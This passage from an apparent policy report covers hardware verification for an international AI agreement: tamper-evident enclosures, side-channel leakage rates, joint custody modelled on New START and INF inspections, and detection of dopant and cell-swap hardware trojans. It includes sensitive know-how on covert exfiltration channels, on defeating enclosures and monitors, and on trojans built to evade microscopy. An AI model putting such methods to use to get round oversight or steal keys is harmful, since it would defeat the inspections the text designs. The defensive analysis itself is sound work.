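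All these figures come from tests with needles. An attacker could also use plastic tools, lasers or strong magnetic fields, which might disturb the radio waves much less. A host might object to the system because it puts a transmitter inside a machine that reads the host's secrets.

Two other ideas aim to protect large volumes without a delicate cover. Engineers can spin a simple mesh around the computer so that an attacker has to work on a moving target, but a heavy rack full of cables and coolant pipes leaves little room for one. Researchers have also extended radio fingerprinting to an entire room. The inspecting party chooses random positions for movable reflectors, and the host has to return the matching radio response. Like the nonce in remote attestation, the random positions keep the host from reusing an old recording. The host could still try to answer from a replica, so the method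 depends on the room being too complicated to copy or simulate accurately.

### Heat, cables and broken parts

An AI rack is hard to seal in a box because all its heat has to leave through the enclosure. A leading NVIDIA chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 could produce about 86 kilowatts. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing cooling air through metal-coated foam, which leaves no straight path for a probe and has an exact shape that a radio system could fingerprint. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. The enclosure's barrier could also run between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

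Power and fiber connections create similar openings. The enclosure has to detect a tool slid in beside a cable, and the machine has to encrypt or otherwise protect any data that leaves through the cable. This favors a large enclosure that holds many chips, because chips constantly exchange data, and if each had its own enclosure, the links between them would run outside and need that protection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the fast links of an NVIDIA H100 would take the equivalent of roughly 3 percent of the chip's computing power.

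Hardware failures are a reason to keep the enclosure small, because repairs require opening it. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. That is at most about 363 hardware failures, or one per chip every 6.5 years. At that rate, a sealed server with eight chips would have a failure about every ten months, and a sealed rack of 72 would have one about every five weeks. Operators can probably clear some of these by restarting a machine, so there should be fewer physical repairs, but a rack-sized enclosure would still need opening far more often than inspectors would like.

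The parties could install more chips than they need and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in a rack where every chip connects through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts its neighbors' connections. Unlike a commercial server, a shared verifier checks only a sample of the records and has no customers waiting, so it can run slowly, which reduces heat, and keep working with half its chips.

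A larger box is also quicker to design because it depends less on the details of a particular chip. But it gives an attacker more surface to search for a flaw, and a single break-in exposes everything inside. For the rival states in the example, a rack-sized enclosure with plenty of spare chips seems the better choice, because they need to build only one or a few and the host's records would not have to cross between boxes.

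### The FlexHEG enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's report is the second part of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. In this design, a small processor attached to each AI chip would check whether the chip keeps to agreed rules, and an enclosure would protect both. The processor would issue a signed certificate without revealing the chip's work.

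The first of the report's four proposed projects is a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing data centers within one to three years. A team would study how data centers maintain their equipment, then adapt seals, locks and cameras from nuclear inspection and test the combination under realistic conditions, ideally with outsiders trying to defeat it. Adapting existing methods would take an estimated two to ten person-years. The project is designed not to depend on unproven technology such as radio sensing or fingerprinted covers. It also gives lower priority to barriers that resist entry, since Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop those anyway to protect their model weights.

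This is a plan, and nothing in it is as close to a working system as the radio experiments on an ordinary server and a desktop computer. Cankaya points to the company TamperSec for its security research on AI hardware, and expects that published work is only a small part of what exists in the field. A treaty negotiator could not rely on unpublished results, though, and a private company's enclosure would need the same hostile testing as any other.

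The report also describes several ways for a tamper-responding enclosure to disable an AI chip. Capacitors could send a damaging surge through it, thousands of tiny built-in fuses could permanently change its circuit, or a nanothermite coating could burn with intense heat. These methods make sense where a state might seize its own chips and use them freely. In a shared verifier, the chips have little value to the host compared with the key, so erasing the key should be enough. Each chip could also send a regular "all OK" signal, and the inspecting party would investigate if a signal stopped.

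Petrie and Aarne accept that FlexHEG can tolerate a few defeats, because anyone who wants to cheat with a large training run has to tamper with thousands of chips. A single shared verifier cannot tolerate even one defeat, so an enclosure good enough for FlexHEG may not be good enough for the verifier.

Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to give full assurance against a highly capable attacker whose methods the defender does not know. He assumes that cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds monitor the machine at all times. The enclosure then only has to make a break-in slow and noticeable enough for those guards to catch it.

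### Leaks through the walls

An enclosure that keeps tools out may still let information escape. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposed hashing all the data on a data center's cables, but a host could bypass the cables by hiding a transmitter in a server. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the ways to do this. The rates below are among those it cites.

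| Path | Demonstrated rate (bits per second) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300,000 | At point-blank range; 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete |
| Ultrasound through air | 800,000 | Purpose-built transmitter, 0.7 m away |
| Ultrasound through steel | 17.4 million | Purpose-built transmitter, 63.5 mm of steel |
| Power cable | 1,000 | Software varies the processor's power draw |
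| Low-frequency magnetic field | 40 | Software varies the processor's load; 1.5 m, through a metal cage that blocks radio |

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits. Sending it would take about nine hours at the rate shown for steel, three weeks at the best rate for memory chips, and about three and a half years at 5,000 bits per second.

MIRI argues that leakage needs only to be limited, because the inspecting party can tolerate a slow leak. A host hiding a large training run has to move a great deal of data between machines, and a few thousand bits per second are useless for the usual way of training, in which machines constantly combine their results. Running a hidden model for users is borderline at that speed. Ending leakage altogether would be much harder, because low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal that stops radio waves,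 but these fields carry data only slowly.

The size of the leak follows from a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. If B is the width of the frequency band, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise, then the greatest possible rate is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

The defender can weaken the signal with shielding or raise the noise by broadcasting more of it. To limit a 1 GHz-wide band to 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels below it. Some existing shielded enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. But an AI rack needs openings for air, thick power cables and many fibers, and each opening makes that performance harder to reach.

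MIRI's design therefore combines a cheaper sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks with jammers inside it. Cables, pipes and air pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. The inspecting party controls the jamming noise, so the host can't predict and subtract it. The inspecting party can detect a hidden transmitter by subtracting the noise from what its own receivers pick up, or by listening during unannounced pauses in the jamming. A host that wants to avoid detection has to keep its signal weak.

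Power cables need separate treatment because a filter that blocks fast signals must still pass the supply's slow alternating current, and commercial filters typically also pass a band of several kilohertz. If that band is 10 kHz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, one cable can carry 10,000 bits per second, and 64 cables can carry 640,000. MIRI proposes jamming the cables as well as filtering them, and expects this to cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. To stop ultrasound, the design leaves air gaps between racks, puts vibration isolators under them, and lets the cooling water fall through open air in a transparent tank.

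The physics behind this argument is well established, but nobody has built the design. The argument rests on a three-week survey, and its author invites readers to find channels the list leaves out. Each missed channel would add to the total rate. The cited experiments also show only what researchers have achieved with particular devices, and a state could do better. MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to build a prototype and attack it before relying on one. The shielding could also be tampered with, so guards and inspectors would have to protect it.

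### Why the verifier needs a stricter limit

The inspecting party worries about what the host sends out of the monitored servers, while the host worries about what its rival receives from the verifier. A data rate too low for practical secret training would still be disastrous for the host's confidential records, because the secrets that matter in the verifier can be very small. At 1,000 bits per second, a hidden transmitter could send a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second and some 3,600 pages of plain text in a day. At one bit per second, it could still send the key in just over four minutes.

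Cankaya draws the same distinction and warns that a leak of even fewer than ten bits from the verifier could matter. One bit is enough to reveal whether the host's army uses a particular model. The verifier is also a more likely source of deliberate leaks, because it contains programmable equipment that the inspecting party supplied or controls and that works directly on model weights and customer data.

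The covert-adversary argument is less reassuring for the host here. The inspecting party would also prefer not to be caught, so sensors and surprise inspections can deter it. But a host that finds a transmitter after a month cannot take back what the transmitter sent. The host therefore has to rely more on prevention, and a limit in the thousands of bits per second is too high.

Heavy shielding is feasible because the checking equipment is small. Cankaya estimates that it could fit in as few as three racks, which the parties can shield much more heavily than a whole data center. He considers the strictest existing shielded rooms, which governments use for secret information, unsuitable for mass deployment, but that objection doesn't apply to a single side room. The host would normally want to build the shielding and run the jammers itself to protect its own secrets. The inspecting party would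 have to be able to examine the shield, so that the host could not use it to conceal tampering.

Some protections could interfere with others. A jammer close to the rack might drown out the radio signal that detects intrusion, so the parties would have to keep its noise out of the case or pause it during each measurement. A regular "all OK" signal protects the inspecting party, but the host will worry that small changes in its timing or brightness carry hidden data. The gateway described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* is meant to erase such channels on optical links. The host also has to treat the inspecting party's cameras, sensors and electronic seals as possible spying devices. One of them could record a signal that the shield blocks, and an inspector could carry the recording out at the next visit.

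RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes small, isolated facilities for running AI models, with one-way data links and strict separation between parts of the system. RAND judges that they can be built with existing technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Those limits would matter much less for a shared verifier, which has one task, no customers and little need for a network. The verifier's power supply is harder to isolate, and Cankaya lists delivering power securely to the checking equipment as an open problem.

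## Who holds the keys, and who watches the people who enter?

An enclosure like those Petrie and Aarne describe slows a break-in, but somebody still has to notice it, and somebody has to open the rack when a part fails. If the host holds the only key, the inspecting party has to rely on the host to report each opening. Giving the only key to the inspecting party leaves the host with a rival's locked computer in its building. The two rivals therefore need rules about who can open the rack and who must be present.

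### What joint custody means

Joint custody is an arrangement in which neither party can reach or move an object without the other's participation or knowledge. Requiring participation is a much stronger guarantee, because the rack stays shut unless both parties act, as when a door has two locks and each party keeps the key to one. If the arrangement guarantees only knowledge, either party could get in alone, but the other would find out. It has to find out soon, before it has relied on many doubtful verdicts.

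When the rack is on the host's territory, a second lock can't guarantee that the other party takes part in every entry, because the host can cut the lock off and will only be forced to leave evidence of doing so. Joint custody therefore depends mostly on the other party being able to find out whether the host entered alone.

Several familiar arrangements resemble joint custody but guarantee less.

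| Arrangement | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Escorted access | Visitors move only in the company of the owner's staff | The owner can enter alone once the visitors leave |
| Two-person rule | Nobody enters alone | Both people may work for the same party |
| Observation | An outsider watches a procedure | The outsider cannot stop it and learns nothing about entries at other times |
| Joint custody | Neither party can reach the object without the other's knowledge or participation | A party's own people may betray it |

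The two-person rule protects an organisation against one disloyal employee, but two employees who follow the same government's orders can still satisfy it. An observer at an annual inspection learns only what happened that day. Continuous observation of the rack is more useful because it can supply the knowledge that joint custody requires.

With two locks, one lost key stops all work. Electronic locks can instead open for any m out of n cards. If the host holds a cards and the inspecting party holds b, both have to take part as long as m is larger than a and larger than b. With three cards each and m = 4, neither party can open the rack alone, and together they can still open it after losing any two cards. A neutral state could hold two more cards to break a deadlock, but it and the host would then have five, enough to open the rack without the inspecting party.

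### A power cut, a bribe and a fire

If the host cuts the power to the side room for ten minutes and blames the grid, the cameras go dark and the inspecting party can't tell whether the outage was an accident or cover for a break-in. Batteries inside the sealed space would keep the cameras running through a short outage. For longer ones, the parties could agree in advance to treat any unwatched rack as if it had been opened, whatever the reason. The inspecting party would then stop accepting verdicts until both sides had examined the machine, and nobody would have to prove that the outage was deliberate.

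The host also commands the police, who can remove a guard at any time. Even a treaty may give the host a formal way to do this. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* to New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a host to notify the other side that an inspector had a criminal conviction or had broken the inspection rules. The other side then had to recall the inspector promptly. Joint custody can survive such an expulsion only if the inspecting party learns of it quickly and has agreed with the host on what happens next.

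A bribed guard is harder to deal with because both parties appear to be present when everyone in the room is working for the host. The inspecting party can reduce this risk by applying the two-person rule to its own staff. Suppose it rotates 12 guards, each with a 2 percent chance of taking a bribe. If guards work alone, the chance that at least one shift falls to a corrupt guard is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent. If they work in pairs, the host needs at least two corrupt guards, and the chance of that is about 2 percent. The calculation assumes that guards yield to bribes independently, which may not be true of friends who share a posting. Cankaya notes that the host may also want inspectors to watch one another, since a compromised inspector could carry secrets out.

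A workable agreement has to let firefighters in without waiting for a rival's representative, so in an emergency the rival is guaranteed only to know about the entry, not to take part in it. A gas system that puts out fires without anyone opening the room would make such entries rarer. After an emergency entry, the parties should treat the rack as opened, even if the fire was plainly real, because otherwise a host could stage one. The host would gain little while the rack stands idle, because it still has to hand over hashes of its jobs as they run, and the parties can check that backlog later.

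### Inspection equipment under New START

New START shows how two states that distrusted each other handled inspection instruments. Inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. If the two sides could not agree on detectors from the host, they used the inspecting party's, which put a foreign electronic device near the host's missiles.

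The inspecting party first had to supply one example of each model for purchase or examination, and the host had 30 days to decide whether to allow it. The inspecting party could then bring one to three sets to each airport where its inspectors would arrive. The host had up to eight hours to examine them, and its technicians could partly take them apart, without damaging them, in front of the inspecting party. The sets then stayed at the airport in tamper-proof containers inside a secure room. The host could provide containers with the inspecting party's locks and seals, and representatives of both parties had to be present when anyone opened them.

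On a later visit, the inspectors checked the containers, picked a set and spent up to four hours testing it. If someone had tampered with every container, the inspectors could use another set they had brought, once the host had examined it. When the host supplied the detectors, the inspecting party's technicians took them apart, and that party's seals closed the containers. Having each side examine the devices the other supplies is a useful rule for a shared verifier.

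Inspectors and hosts divided custody of satellite receivers more finely. The host provided the receivers, which inspectors used to confirm that they were at the missile silo they had chosen. The inspectors tested two receivers at two known points, one chosen by an escort and the other by an inspector, then sealed them in a case that the escort carried. At the silo, the inspectors checked the case for signs of entry before the escort opened it in front of them. The host therefore had the receivers for the whole journey, but the inspectors could check for tampering. If they found a broken seal, they could only record it and continue.

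The host also supplied the camera, and its escort took every photograph from an angle the two sides had agreed on beforehand. The inspectors confirmed that each print was sharp, and the team leader and an escort signed each copy that went into the report. Inspectors could not use their personal electronics at the site. If the host thought any device could do something unconnected with the inspection, it could impound the device until the inspectors left the country.

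All this was routine for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts the limit at 18 inspections a year, ten of one type and eight of the other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification systems of New START and two earlier treaties, and reports that they detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. That record would not include violations that nobody detected. The neutron detectors were also far easier to examine than an AI server.

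None of these rules is in force today. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the United States had considered Russia noncompliant since 2022, partly because it refused inspections. In November 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether he would propose inspections in the United States, Russia and China. He replied that he thought it would be fine, according to Kolinichenko's *Трамп допустил проведение инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, Китае и России* (2026), published on a Russian state news site.

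### Watching the gates of missile plants

New START inspectors left after each visit, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let inspectors stay. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 to ban a class of missiles. On July 2, 1988, a team of 24 Americans arrived at a former missile assembly plant in Votkinsk, and a Soviet team of about the same size arrived at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors could not enter the plants, but according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, they could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter 24 hours a day for up to 13 years.

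This arrangement, which negotiators call portal monitoring, let the inspecting party see what left the site but very little of what happened inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans at Votkinsk could install their own equipment, watch the exits and inspect certain railcars as they left. At Magna, American escorts and Soviet inspectors together installed the wiring, backup generators and monitoring equipment. By mid-October the Soviet team was monitoring traffic from its own data center, and equipment installed later included gate switches and closed-circuit television. Each side kept one of the two originals of every inspection report.

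Almost every right applied in both countries, so a restriction at Votkinsk soon affected the Soviet inspectors at Magna, and vice versa. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as a complication for the people running the sites, but it must also have discouraged petty obstruction. Monitoring ended at both plants after almost 13 years, on May 31, 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

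An inspecting party could copy this arrangement by posting guards at the door of the verifier's side room. They would see everyone who entered but nothing of the host's other halls. Guards at Votkinsk, however, were looking for missiles, which need a truck or a railcar, whereas a device that corrupts the verifier could fit inside a shirt button. Guards at the side room would therefore have to search people on the way in as well as watch them, and the host would want to search everyone on the way out.

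The START treaty of 1991 also provided for portal monitoring, and its rules covered the inspecting party's equipment on its way to the plant. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol* required an inventory of the cargo at least ten days before the airplane landed. The host checked the cargo against this list, and both sides signed a joint inventory of what had arrived. If they did this at the airport, each side put its own seals on the repacked cargo, and they examined the seals together at the plant. The inspectors could also watch each transfer of the cargo between vehicles. Another annex let them keep spare parts at the site, which would suit a machine that needs regular repairs.

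### The internet's root key

Civilians run a joint procedure for using a key much more like the verifier's signing key. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and a chain of signatures protects these translations. A single cryptographic key is at the top of that chain. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. According to ICANN's *Inside the Room*, ICANN staff and independent security experts meet about four times a year to use it.

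The independent experts, called trusted community representatives, take part in the ceremony as well as observe it. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of them describes checking the tamper-evident bags, seals and serial numbers, and holding a physical key to one of the inner boxes needed for the ceremony. Outside auditors also attend, and ICANN broadcasts the ceremony live.

A 2018 Packet Clearing House script for a similar ceremony, which the organisation runs for its own keys, fills 28 pages and has a space beside each step for initials and the time. One person opens the safe and records the opening in its log. The equipment goes on a table where everyone can see it, and someone reads the bag and serial numbers aloud. Reading them aloud means that a substitution has to fool everyone in the room, not just the person holding the list.

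The participants in these ceremonies, however, are colleagues who all want the key to stay safe. ICANN controls both buildings and could drill into the boxes without the representatives, who could find the damage at the next ceremony, perhaps three months later. Two states sharing a verifier would need to detect a break-in sooner, and they could not broadcast the inside of a room where a machine reads military records.

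### Apple's servers and the embedded evaluators

Apple combines physical inspection with attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them during manufacturing, before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again using independent sources of data, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives the certificate that a user's device requires before sending data only after these checks.

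The order of these steps is worth copying because a chip's signature alone cannot show that someone has examined the machine around it. Here, users' devices accept signatures only from machines that have passed a physical check. Two rivals could likewise add the rack's key to their list of accepted keys only after both had inspected the hardware.

But the observer monitors an event, and Apple keeps the servers afterwards. Between inspections, customers rely on Apple's tamper switch and staff. Apple (2026) has published an assurance report on its controls over the system that provisions the servers, covering the year to April 2026. The company also gives security researchers tools for examining the software. Both help against mistakes and rogue employees, but neither gives an outsider a lock or a seal. Apple has also begun extending the service to Google Cloud, where another company will run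 the building for the first time.

AI companies have promised something that sounds closer to resident inspectors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit embedded outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. It is unclear whether these evaluators will have physical access to servers. They could do much of their work, such as testing models and reading internal documents, at a desk. Unless they can detect or block access to a machine, they can only observe what the company lets them see.

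### Cameras that both sides can check

Even with guards, the rack will be unattended at times, and video can cover those hours. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) argues for data centers with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access, together with access controls and attestation that outsiders can verify. Aarne adds that many of these components exist but lack precise standards, so governments can't yet mandate them or write them into an agreement.

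The inspecting party fears that a camera in the verifier's room could produce false footage, and the host fears that it could spy by reading a screen or a blinking light. Both can examine the camera's insides before installation and put their own seals on its housing. The host can also check the camera's view and cover any indicator lights. Each side could supply one camera, with the two mounted so that they film each other. If someone approached one side's camera, the other side's camera would record them.

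The footage can stay in the building, protected much like the host's job records. Suppose a camera signs each hour of footage F, producing a signature s. The host picks a random number r and immediately sends the inspecting party the hash H(F ‖ s ‖ r). On the next visit, inspectors choose some hours at random. The host shows them F, s and r for each, and they check the signature and recompute the hash. The host cannot change the footage after sending the hash, and changing it earlier would require forging the signature. The random number protects the host, because without it a compromised camera could alter a few pixels until the hash encoded part of a secret.

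This scheme relies on a signing key inside the camera, which an attacker could try to steal, and it can't help if the camera is filming a replica of the room. Still, an attacker would have to defeat the camera and the seals in the same few minutes. Other sensors should follow Cankaya's simpler rule and send the inspecting party nothing except an alarm.

### Replacing a failed part

Suppose a server inside the rack fails, leaving too few chips to keep up with the weekly checks. The parties might replace the whole server with a spare as follows.

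1. The rack logs the failure, and both parties receive the same message with the time and the server's serial number. The host keeps handing over hashes of its jobs, so it could not gain an unchecked week by breaking the server on purpose.

2. Two technicians from the inspecting party arrive, and two escorts from the host meet them. The escorts compare every tool with a list that the inspecting party sent ahead, and phones stay outside. If an escort suspects that a tool has a second purpose, the host impounds it. Both sides write down their views and each keeps a copy, as under START. These checks address the host's fear that a visitor will bring in a recorder or transmitter.

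3. Before anyone opens the rack, all four people examine its locks, seals and walls. An escort photographs them, a technician compares the pictures with those from the last visit, and both sign the prints. The technicians also review some random hours of video. Opening the rack will destroy its seals, so this is the last chance to find signs of an earlier break-in, which is what the inspecting party fears.

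4. They choose a spare. Suppose four spares are in a cabinet with two locks, each spare under the seals of both parties. Each side writes a number from 1 to 4 on a folded paper, and they unfold the papers together. They add the numbers and, if the total is above 4, subtract 4. Neither side can steer the result, so a party that had doctored one spare would have only a one in four chance of getting it into the rack. The parties can send another spare for laboratory examination. The log records both numbers and the serial number of the chosen spare.

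5. The technicians shut the rack down and leave it without power until its working memory has faded, which protects the host's records. Each side then opens its own lock. The enclosure's sensors erase the signing key, as they would in a break-in. A maintenance setting that kept the key would be more convenient, but a thief could try to switch it on. One technician removes the failed server in full view of an escort and a camera. The old seals go into a bag that both sides sign, in case either wants to study them.

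6. The failed server goes into a second bag with both parties' seals, and then into a cabinet with two locks in the same room. As at the rack's final disposal, the two sides examine the server together on the premises and then destroy it, so the host's secrets stay in the building and the inspecting party can look for sabotage. They film this and sign a record of the serial numbers. The internet's key holders also retire hardware this way. ICANN scheduled the destruction of two hardware security modules at its April 2026 ceremony and two more in August.

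7. The technicians install the spare. Both sides compare the inside of the rack with reference photographs and count the tools, so that nobody leaves a device behind. Each side closes its lock and applies a new seal. One person reads the seal numbers aloud while two others, one from each side, write them down.

8. The rack restarts and generates a new signing key inside its protected module. Both sides copy the public half of the key, which lets them check signatures but not make them, and the inspecting party strikes the old key off its list. They compare the software's attested measurement with the approved value. Then they run test records, some of which contain violations, to see whether the verdicts are right. This addresses the fear of a forged report. Changing the key is quick because it has only two users. The internet's new root key, by contrast, appeared in public in January 2025,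 and DNS-OARC, an association of domain name operators, gave October 11, 2026 as the date for its first signature.

9. The host searches the technicians as they leave, because one of them could have copied something during the repair. Both sides sign two originals of the report, and each keeps one. The rack then works through the backlog of records.

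## How can one side check hardware that the other supplied?

Seals, enclosures and joint custody cannot remove a trojan that the supplier hid in the machine beforehand, so the other party needs some way to check what is inside it.

In the example, the host supplies the rack's circuit boards and the inspecting party checks them. The same methods would work with the roles reversed.

### Choosing boards at random

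The host delivers 20 identical boards. The inspecting party picks one to go into the rack and five, still unused, to take home and dismantle. Both parties have to seal all 20 boards before anyone draws numbers, because otherwise the host could swap the chosen board afterwards.

If one of the 20 boards is bad, it has a 1 in 20 chance of going into the rack and a 1 in 4 chance of going to the laboratory. Otherwise it is among the 14 spares, where it does no harm unless a repair puts it in the rack. A rack that uses five boards over its life has a 1 in 4 chance of receiving the bad one.

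The host could also doctor several boards. The table assumes that a teardown always recognises a doctored board.

| Doctored boards out of 20 | Chance that the board in use is doctored | Chance that the five teardowns find a doctored board | Chance that a doctored board goes into use and the teardowns find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 15% | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 25% | 81% | 6% |
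| 10 | 50% | 98% | 1% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The host's chance of success peaks at 8 percent, with three doctored boards. A host that fears exposure would do better to doctor only one, though it would still be five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. That ratio equals the number of boards the inspecting party dismantles, regardless of how many the host delivers. A larger delivery makes the doctored board less likely to be either used or found.

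### A flaw in every board

A host that controls the design or the factory can put the same flaw in all 20 boards. The draw then makes no difference, and everything depends on whether a teardown recognises the flaw. If each teardown has a 10 percent chance of doing so, all five miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the inspecting party finds it with probability 41 percent. In general, if a single check recognises the flaw with probability p, then n checks find it with probability

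1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each teardown has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the inspecting party would need to tear down 29 boards to be 95 percent sure of finding it, which is more than the host delivered.

Cankaya applies the same formula to random samples of computing records, where p is the share of records that are false. He assumes that every check finds any flaw in the record. On that assumption, 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the records are false. Checking hundreds of records by computer is much easier than dismantling hundreds of boards in a laboratory.

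For teardowns, the key assumption is that each one has an independent chance of finding the flaw. A 10 percent chance per teardown makes sense if the flaw is visible but analysts usually miss it because of dust, a blurred image or fatigue, since the next board gives them a fresh chance. If the method cannot show this kind of flaw at all, 29 teardowns are no better than one. So a party that thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that its method works on the flaw should put its chance of success after five teardowns at about 10 percent, not 41. Using different methods on different boards can improve its chances more than repeating one method.

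### What a microscope can find

A circuit board's components are large enough to photograph and compare with the layout, but the chips on it are much harder to check. A digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each do one simple operation. An attacker at the factory could plant a hardware trojan by swapping some cells for others or by putting working cells where the design has only filler.

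*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a laboratory can find such changes in four chips from successive manufacturing generations. A red team introduced ten differences at random positions between each chip and its design file by adding or replacing cells. Across the four chips, the differences affected 40 of 3.4 million cells.

The other group, the blue team, had to find them. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until it reached the layer with the cells, then photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the pictures with the design file and cropped an image of each cell. Where the design had filler, the software looked for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright spots in a working cell. It compared each of the remaining cells with a reference picture of the same cell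 type.

| Generation | Cells | Area examined | Differences found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found every difference in the three older chips but missed three replaced cells in the newest one, which also produced most of the false alarms. Dust and debris caused 161 false alarms across the four chips. A few hundred false alarms are manageable because an analyst can look at each one.

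The method would be much harder to use on the chips that run AI models. At the 28 nm chip's imaging and false-alarm rates, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to photograph an 800-square-millimeter chip, and a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms. More microscopes would shorten the imaging time, but newer chips have smaller features and probably need slower, sharper imaging.

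The blue team also had the design file. AI chip makers keep their design files secret, and without one an inspecting party can only compare units with each other. That can reveal one board that differs from the rest in a set of 20, but not a flaw that all 20 share. Some tests avoid dismantling a suspect chip by comparing its power draw or emissions with those of a chip known to be good (a "golden chip"). In slides for a talk, Becker (2013) pointed out the weakness of this approach by asking how one would get a golden chip.

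### Changes that are nearly invisible

Becker's talk presented a trojan designed to escape detection under a microscope. Manufacturers add small amounts of other materials, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. By changing the dopants in a few existing transistors, an attacker can make a circuit misbehave without adding or moving anything, so the wiring looks correct on every layer. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the team tried the method on two designs, including the random number generator in a family of Intel processors.

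A random number generator is a good target in a shared verifier because the rack's protected module needs one to create its signing key. A host that could predict the numbers could work out the key and forge reports without opening the rack. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none existed, because a state that had planted one would keep quiet about it.

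Some electron microscopy methods can make differences in dopants visible, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), so Cankaya's description of dopant trojans as nearly impossible to detect, even with electron microscopy, seems somewhat too strong. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues expect that getting uniformly good images of a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. An inspecting party could perhaps use these methods on only a few critical circuits, such as the random number generator, if it knew where they were.

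Dorschel and colleagues also found a problem that doesn't involve dopants. After the 2023 study, it was unclear whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images or from the cells themselves. In innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, who worked on both studies, had hoped that machine learning would catch the changes his team missed. To find the cause of the misses, the researchers went back to the 2023 images. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then compared cell types that have the same width but different functions.

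Even with the noise removed, some pairs of cell types were indistinguishable by this measure. There were five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 40 nm and 90 nm, and none at 65 nm. Most of the closest pairs do opposite things. For example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. Sharper images of the same kind would probably not help much with the worst pairs, because the limitation lies mostly in the cell designs.

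On the original test, the new method found every planted change and produced fewer false alarms than the old one on three of the four chips. It did worse on the 65 nm chip because it mistook bright specks for vias.

To show what an attacker could do, the researchers altered the design of a small open-source processor called Ibex, swapping three cells in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version. The swaps made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read protected memory, including stored keys. The researchers worked from design files and the existing images of the same cells, and did not manufacture the altered chips.

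An inspecting party could catch this trojan without a microscope by running a program that attempts something forbidden. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a trojan that waited for a secret trigger would need significantly more changed cells. This helps the defender, because a trojan designed to evade tests would leave more changes to find under a microscope. An attacker could try to make every change using indistinguishable pairs of cells, but that would restrict which circuits it could build.

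Their study favors the inspecting party by assuming that the original design is honest and that the attacker only swaps cells from the factory's standard set. A state that controls the factory could also alter the manufacturing process. If the designer put a trojan into the official design, the chip would match the design file, so a comparison could not find the trojan.

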